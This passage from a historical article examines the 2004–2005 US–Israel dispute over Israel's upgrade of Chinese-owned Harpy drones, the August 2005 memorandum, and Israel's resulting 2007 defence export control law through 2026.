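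American pressure probably hastened Yaron's departure, even if nobody formally demanded it, because he could hardly do his job if the Pentagon would not speak to him. But after six years in the post he could have been retiring in the ordinary way, and no document would record an unwritten condition. The Pentagon's denial came in December 2004, so it does not establish what officials wanted the following summer. When The Forward asked Feith that autumn about the allegation that he had requested Yaron's removal, Feith declined to comment.

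### A feud or a policy?

Some Israelis blamed the crisis on a feud between Feith and Yaron. In January 2005 a defence analyst told Globes that the spare parts were unimportant and called the affair a childish spat that "would have ended a long time ago" without the personal hostility. According to Scoop, Israeli sources told Yediot Aharonot that Feith was making his claims because he felt under pressure from an FBI investigation. Yaron told Haaretz that half a day with his Pentagon counterpart should have been enough to resolve the matter. He said it had taken the Americans "a whole year and a thousand questions" to understand that he had told the truth.

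Ephraim Sneh said in the autumn of 2005 that the two sides had resolved their substantive differences and that other motives were prolonging the dispute. He would not say what those motives were or which Americans were to blame.

Feith said the dispute was about policy, not personalities. He told The Forward that the United States was worried about China's military build-up and had worked on the problem "with the European Union, with Russia and with Israel". Mitchell, who had served under the previous administration, gave a similar account. He said Israeli transfers to China had caused some concern in the past but led to little action, and that Washington had since become much more sensitive about arms sales to China by any country.

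American policy towards Europe supports Feith. In the same months, the Bush administration campaigned against European plans to lift the 1989 arms embargo on China. France and Germany led the calls to end it, according to China Daily (2005), and the EU had aimed to do so by the end of June. The EU dropped that date under American pressure and after China passed a law in March authorising force against Taiwan if it declared independence.

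The European campaign also gave Washington a reason to be strict with Israel. European officials reportedly pointed to Israel's arms sales to China, and the Americans assured them that they would not favour Israel. Overlooking the Harpys would have broken that promise.

Congress was also moving against arms sales to China. On 25 May 2005 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from firms that transferred arms to China, the Arms Control Association reported. In July the House passed another bill, which threatened sanctions against European and other firms that supplied China with weapons or restricted dual-use goods. The Senate had not finished work on either measure when the Association reported on the August settlement. These votes came too late to explain the boycott of December 2004, but they show that opposition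 to arming China extended well beyond Feith's office. According to Shichor, six months before the Harpy dispute broke out, the United States had also reportedly blocked Israeli defence firms from bidding directly for security work at the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

The pressure lasted too long to be explained by a feud, though a feud could explain why the Pentagon shunned Yaron. The analyst in Globes predicted that the anger would probably abate within six weeks and that the affair would stay between the two defence establishments, but by June Rice was discussing it in public. Mofaz had put Bodinger in charge of the talks by March, yet the American demands grew harsher in July. Feith left the Pentagon that summer and Yaron left his post soon afterwards, but Washington withheld full cooperation until Israel carried out the August agreement. The outstanding conditions included a new export law,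 which had nothing to do with either man.

Israeli officials also told the Arms Control Association that they suspected American objections to Israeli arms sales elsewhere were often meant to protect American firms from competition. They cited India, where the United States was considering selling its Patriot missile defence system while preventing Israel from selling the Arrow, which the United States and Israel had developed together. Sneh called this "one of the great absurdities of U.S.-Israeli relations". American officials replied that the Arrow, unlike the Patriot, exceeded the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km.

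Kumaraswamy thinks commercial interests also sometimes lay behind American objections to sales to China. That is hard to believe in the Harpy case, because American firms had not had an arms market in China to protect since 1989.

### The parts and the compensation

From December 2004 Washington wanted Israel to keep the Harpy components that China had sent. In January the Associated Press reported that Israel had agreed, but the defence ministry denied this. In May PINR wrote, citing a senior Chinese official, that Israel had "returned the drone without upgrading". In June Haaretz reported that Israel would not send the parts back. Ynet's *China cries foul over arms deal* described the Haaretz story as a report that Israel had already confiscated them.

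The May report that Israel had returned the parts depends on one unnamed Chinese official, who had an interest in saying that China had recovered its property. Globes took the story from PINR, and Globes's own Israeli source confirmed the general direction but not a delivery. Haaretz named Sharon and Mofaz as the officials who decided in June to withhold the parts, which Washington had been demanding for six months. If Israel had returned everything in May, it would have had nothing to withhold in June. Most likely PINR's source was describing a compromise that later fell through, and Israel kept the parts. Reports from that summer do not cover what Israel did with them afterward, and it could have returned them quietly later.

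It is also unclear whether Israel compensated China for breaking the contract. Globes wrote in May that Israel would probably have to, and Haaretz reported in June that the government expected to pay. After the August settlement, the Arms Control Association wrote that Israel would first end the Harpy deal and was still negotiating compensation. None of these reports gives a sum or says that Israel paid. China could cite the Phalcon affair as a precedent, but the Harpy deal was far smaller, so any payment probably would have been too.

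### China's response

China blamed the United States and was gentle with Israel. Tang Jiaxuan, a state councillor responsible for foreign relations, arrived in Israel on 25 December 2004, ten days after the dispute became public. His visit was the most senior by a Chinese official in nearly five years. "Any interference from any country in the world is groundless and unreasonable," he told reporters in Jerusalem. But he and Shalom avoided a question about how cancelling the Harpy deal would affect Chinese-Israeli relations, and Tang invited Sharon to Beijing.

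In February 2005 Lu Jing, political counsellor at the Chinese embassy in Tel Aviv, told The Jerusalem Post that China had learned from the Phalcon affair that Israel's government was not the only one at fault. "I can't say we are satisfied," he said, but "this time we kept everything in". On 19 June Shalom apologised over the arms sales. The same day, the visiting Chinese foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, promised him that trade between China and Israel would double by 2008. China criticised Washington more directly once Israel had given way. On 30 June a foreign ministry spokesman, Liu Jianchao, said he hoped the United States "can stop interfering in our affairs", according to Reuters' *China* (2005).

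Shichor gives several reasons for China's restraint. The upgrade was a fairly small deal, China still had most if not all of its drones, and it would soon be able to build its own. No Chinese leader had lost face, whereas Israel had promised the Phalcon to President Jiang Zemin personally. Shichor thinks the main reason was that China realised Israel had no choice, and Lu's remarks support him. Many Chinese internet users were less forgiving. One wrote that when Israel needed Chinese help one day, "we shall firmly say 'no'!"

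Unofficial Chinese sources had threatened sanctions against Israeli companies, but these do not seem to have followed. Evron describes China's attitude as forgiving and reports that trade between the two countries, about $860 million in 2000, tripled within five years and passed $8 billion by 2012. But he thinks Israel lost influence in Beijing. China had sought close relations partly because it overestimated Israel's power in Washington. Israel had also used its arms trade to influence Chinese policy in the Middle East. In the 1980s it persuaded China to stop sending ballistic missiles to Arab countries in return for an end to Israeli arms sales to Taiwan. Evron writes that after 2005 Israel had no substantial means of seeking such a bargain again.

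## The August 2005 understanding and the export controls that followed

Donald Rumsfeld and Shaul Mofaz signed the memorandum on 12 August 2005, according to The Forward. Four days later their ministries announced it in a short joint statement, published by the U.S. Department of Defense (2005). The statement describes an understanding "designed to remedy problems of the past" and promises "additional steps" in the coming months. It mentions neither China nor the Harpy and sets out no terms. The memorandum is classified, so public knowledge of its contents comes from officials and journalists.

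### What officials described

Bryan Whitman, the Pentagon spokesman, told The Washington Times that under the agreement Israel would adopt the Wassenaar controls and reorganise how its defence ministry supervised exports. The two governments would also use "a consultative process" to "reach a common understanding" on arms sales to China. Pentagon officials told the Arms Control Association that Israel had offered to start with controls on dual-use sensors and lasers. The two sides were still negotiating how closely Israel would follow the rest of the arrangement. Washington would restore joint projects over several months, as Israel carried out its side of the agreement.

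Israel would follow the Wassenaar rules without becoming a member. According to Uzi Eilam's *Defense Export Control in 2007* (2007), published by an Israeli security institute, members must belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other weapons agreements, a condition Israel does not meet. As a non-member, Israel uses the arrangement's control lists but does not have to report its sales to the members and does not see their reports.

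### Did Washington gain a veto?

Pentagon spokesman Paul Swiergosz told the Arms Control Association that the memorandum "doesn't create any veto power for the United States". According to the Association, Israel had not pledged to notify Washington before exporting or to obtain its approval. The United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005) reports that Whitman also ruled out a veto but said US officials would be informed and consulted. Israel's ambassador, Daniel Ayalon, said that "the major principle is mutual consultation".

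In June 2005, defence officials told the Associated Press anonymously that Israel would give the United States authority to veto its arms sales to certain countries, the Mail & Guardian reported. When the two ministries announced the agreement, Keinon wrote in *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* that it was "believed to effectively grant the US a veto" over sales to selected countries. However, the officials spoke before the agreement was finished, and Keinon does not say who believed it granted a veto.

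Evron writes that Washington required a memorandum making US approval necessary for any defence or dual-use export to China. He cites two Israeli newspaper articles from June and July 2005, before the August signing. He has better evidence of how the system later worked. Citing a 2011 Defense News report, he writes that certain items for China needed American approval, and that Washington took so long to decide that deals sometimes fell through.

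The best evidence is a leaked American cable, US Embassy Tel Aviv's *Export Controls* (2006). It describes a March 2006 meeting between Yosi Ben Hanan, the head of SIBAT, the Israeli defence ministry's export department, and David McCormick, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. Ben Hanan said that companies wanting to export defence goods to China had to apply and get both governments' approval first. "There will be no surprises," he added. He also asked Washington to approve some sales it was holding up.

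This amounts to a veto over sales to China. Ben Hanan ran the office that issued the licences, and he was speaking privately to an American official who could have corrected him, but the cable records no correction. The cable is an American summary, and Ben Hanan had good reason to sound obedient, but he would not have needed to ask for approvals if Israel only had to inform the Americans.

The Pentagon's denials may still have been accurate about Israeli exports in general. Whitman's description of the China procedure leaves room for a veto, because if a sale has to wait for a "common understanding", either government can stop it by disagreeing. Alternatively, the two sides may have added the approval requirement after August, while working out the details, but Ben Hanan attributed the procedure to the August document itself. The Israeli government also had a reason to prefer the word "consultation".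 Ayalon was already insisting in June that signing was "not surrender", according to Globes' *Israel's ambassador to US*, and Israeli arms companies feared losing their freedom to do business.

Even a duty to consult would have given Washington much of the same power. Suppose an Israeli company wants to sell China a radar component for $20 million. The Israeli ministry consults the Pentagon, which objects. Israel can formally still approve the sale, but the Pentagon can then withhold information on the F-35 or suspend a joint project, as it did in 2005. The sale is not worth that, so the ministry refuses the licence. After a few such refusals, companies stop applying.

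The sums involved made this threat credible. Ben Hanan told McCormick that Israel had exported $750 million of defence goods to the United States in 2005. At that rate, Israel's sales to America would take less than three years to match the higher end of Evron's $1–2 billion estimate for two decades of arms deals with China. Under a duty to consult, Israel could still have defied Washington over a sale it valued more than American cooperation, but it had not valued even the Phalcon sale that highly.

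The United States also influenced Israeli defence exports to countries outside the China procedure. Ben Hanan told McCormick that Israel understood Washington wanted it to stop defence exports to Venezuela and that it had to comply, although some Israelis suspected the Americans of protecting their own companies there.

### Separating arms sales from arms control

Until 2006 SIBAT both promoted Israel's arms exports and licensed them, issuing 4,000–5,000 licences a year. Refusing a licence meant turning away business the office was supposed to win. The pressure to approve was considerable because, according to Eilam, 80 per cent of the defence industry's development and production was for export. The foreign ministry, which might have warned of trouble with Washington, had little part in the process.

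This arrangement, which American officials regarded as the root of the Phalcon and Harpy crises, can explain only part of them. Evron reports that in April 2000 Prime Minister Ehud Barak hinted to China's president that Israel would complete the Phalcon deal. A more independent licensing office would hardly have overruled him. Eilam also blames Israel's failure to notice early enough how seriously the Americans took arms sales to China.

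Israeli officials thought the faults were small. Ben Hanan said that Israel's own investigations had found "minimal violations" and that the quarrel had been about policy, not crime. In July 2006 Jacob Toren, the new director general of the defence ministry, told the American ambassador that misconduct occurred in much less than one per cent of transactions, according to US Embassy Tel Aviv's *Israeli MOD DG Toren on Export Control Reform* (2006). But with thousands of licences a year, even a tenth of one per cent would mean four or five cases a year, and the Harpy crisis had arisen from work on a single weapon.

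The reform came in stages:

- **October 2005:** Wassenaar controls on sensors and lasers took effect. By December Israel also required a statement naming the final user for every export to China, according to an American cable on Scoop.
- **June–July 2006:** The defence ministry opened a separate export control division, which took over new licence applications from SIBAT.
- **January 2007:** Exporters of dual-use technology began to need permission from the industry ministry, under an order described in Globes' *New controls on exports of dual-use technology*.
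- **July 2007:** The Knesset passed the Defense Export Control Law. It was in force by 31 December, according to US Embassy Tel Aviv's *Israel's New Defense Export Control Act Enters Into Force* (2008).

The law came 23 months after the memorandum. Israel's defence ministry had consulted the United States and other allies while preparing the law, according to Port2Port's *Israel Passes New Export Control Law*.

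Eilam writes that American officials would have liked a system similar to their own, with the foreign ministry in the leading role. Israel instead kept licensing inside the defence ministry. The law gives licensing authority to the ministry's director general and, with the director general's authorisation, to the head of the control division. Separate offices now handled selling and licensing, but both still answered to the defence ministry.

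### What the 2007 law requires

The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007, unofficial English translation) requires a company to get a marketing licence before it promotes or negotiates a deal, and an export licence before it delivers anything. A company cannot get the export licence without the marketing licence unless the ministry grants an exemption. Officials can therefore stop a deal before the customer signs a contract, which would spare Israel the kind of compensation it paid China for the Phalcon.

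The foreign ministry has the most influence at the marketing stage, where two of its employees sit on each committee that advises on licences. If the committee overrides the foreign ministry's objection, the dispute goes to senior officials from the foreign and defence ministries, then to the two directors general and finally to a committee of ministers. The foreign ministry cannot block a deal alone, but it can force ministers to decide. At the export stage, the defence ministry only has to consult it before issuing a licence. In March 2006, foreign ministry officials told the American embassy that the draft disappointed them and that they would fight for a larger role.

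The law also covers the kind of work that caused the Harpy dispute. Companies need a licence to provide a "defense service" to a foreign customer, even inside Israel, and the definition includes both "upgrade" and "maintenance". Had the law applied in 2004, IAI would have needed a licence for its work on China's drones, whether that work was an upgrade or maintenance, unless the ministry had exempted it. A licence can specify a product's technical characteristics, and officials can inspect the equipment to check them. If a licence covered only a replacement radar receiver, a technician who added a camera would be breaking its terms. Exporting without a licence, or in breach of one, normally carries up to three years in prison or a fine. In severe cases, such as breaking a restriction on sales to particular countries, the maximum prison term is five years.

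The law's licensing rules give the United States no role, but Israeli officials can still refuse a sale that Washington opposes, because the law's stated purposes include "foreign relations considerations" and "international obligations". The requirement for American approval that Ben Hanan described came from the classified memorandum. Evron writes that Israel's restrictions on technology for China go further than the 2007 law.

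### Israeli exports to China after the dispute

According to Evron, the Harpy sale was the last known arms deal between Israel and China, and Israel then banned all defence exports to China. Ben Hanan's account suggests a less complete ban, since a procedure for approving sales implies that some might be approved. This may be why The Jerusalem Post ran an article headed *Arms sales to China resume* after the settlement. The items Ben Hanan raised with McCormick were modest. He gave flak jackets as an example of what Washington might approve for countries that worried it, and he mentioned a bid to provide security services at the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

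Israelis who accused their defence ministry of being stricter than Washington used the Olympics as their main example. Critics said that the ministry, which had been the Americans' chief target in 2005, feared another confrontation and so now banned exports that the United States allowed. Evron reports that the ministry's ban on exporting security equipment to China kept Israeli companies out of the Games, where Western companies were highly active.

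The 2006 cable complicates this criticism. Ben Hanan asked Washington to let an Israeli company bid for a contract from General Electric's Chinese business, and he pointed out that an American company might profit too. The cable records no answer from McCormick. At least one part of the ministry wanted the work, so American refusal or delay may have helped keep Israel out. But Ben Hanan's job was to promote exports, and the ministry's export control officials may have taken a harder line.

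Civilian trade grew roughly ninefold between 2000 and 2012 despite the restrictions, but this growth is a poor measure of how much technology China obtained. About 70 per cent of Israel's exports to China came from two companies: Intel's Israeli business, which supplied an Intel subsidiary in China, and Israel Chemicals, which sold mostly fertilisers and minerals. Many Israeli technology companies avoided Chinese partners, even where the law allowed such partnerships, because they feared losing American customers.

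Other companies took more risks. Evron reports that some exporters revealed their software's source code to win Chinese customers. The Chinese company Huawei ran a development centre in Israel through a local firm, Toga Networks. Licensing officials would find such arrangements harder to supervise than a drone contract, particularly since Israeli defence companies could still work with Chinese partners on civilian products.

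### The return of American cooperation

Ayalon had expected Israel to rejoin the F-35 programme once Mofaz signed the memorandum. But in autumn 2005 a Pentagon spokesman told The Forward that the timetable for restoring full cooperation "lies with the Israeli government". In March 2006 McCormick told the Israelis that the early signs were encouraging but they had a long way to go. By July the American ambassador was also expressing encouragement.

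Israel later received the F-35, so its exclusion ended, but none of these officials said when it fully returned to the program. If Washington held to its condition that Israel first pass a new export law, full cooperation cannot have resumed before July 2007. Israel could have rejoined the F-35 program earlier, because the Pentagon was restoring cooperation in stages.

For several years, the United States refused to sell Israel some dual-use goods, partly because of Israel's exports to China. These included supercomputers that could help design ballistic missiles, as well as some software and infrared imaging systems. Globes reported that a source later described an American gesture to Israel as "a prize" for "closing the tap of defense exports to China". By September 2016 relations were good enough for Eric L. Hirschhorn, an American under secretary of commerce, to address the Israeli control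 agency's conference in Tel Aviv. He praised the importance that Israel's government and industry placed on trade controls (Hirschhorn 2016).

### The controls and the Harpy in 2026

The division created in 2006, now called the Defense Export Control Agency, still licenses Israel's defence exports under the 2007 law. The economy ministry generally handles dual-use goods for civilian customers. *Israeli defense firms suspected of illegally exporting missiles to China* (Diaz and Cohen, 2021) reports that in December 2021 prosecutors planned to charge ten people with offences including illegal weapons sales and breaches of the 2007 law, in a case about suspected missile exports to China.

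In November 2025 the agency fined one company 355,950 shekels under the law for signing a memorandum with a foreign firm without a marketing licence, according to Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026). It fined another company 711,900 shekels for violations that included providing a defence service without an export licence. In March 2026 the economy ministry published a draft law that would strengthen controls on civilian dual-use exports and add criminal penalties.

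It is less clear how much say Washington still has. Evron described the approval procedure for China in 2013, and it may have changed since. Informal pressure has continued, however. Breaking Defense reported that the United States pressed Israel during Joe Biden's presidency to limit academic research with China, and that an Israeli defence ministry source called this a "request that cannot be rejected".

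There is little official evidence on whether China copied the Harpy. *China's Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Industry* (Hsu, Murray and colleagues, 2013) lists the Israeli drone as the only anti-radar type among China's main operational drones. It also describes how China had earlier copied Soviet and American drones. A Chinese copy of the Harpy would fit that pattern, but the list includes none, though it does not rule out a copy made after 2013.

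On 8 June 2026, Palladyne AI (2026), an American defence technology company, and IAI announced a plan to make the Harpy and two related drones in the United States and sell them to the American military. Palladyne AI holds an exclusive licence and intended to enter a US Army competition for long-range munitions that autumn, according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* reports that one of the drones, the Mini Harpy, combines a radar-homing seeker with cameras. In 2004, American officials feared that Israel would give China's Harpys a similar ability to find radars that had stopped transmitting.

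The Hebrew Globes article *For the Day China Attacks?* (Elmas, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Taiwanese company Thunder Tiger had recently unveiled loitering munitions that incorporate Israeli technology. A senior Taiwanese source told the newspaper that Taiwan would be glad to deepen the cooperation. An Israeli company supplying such technology would normally need a licence under the 2007 law.
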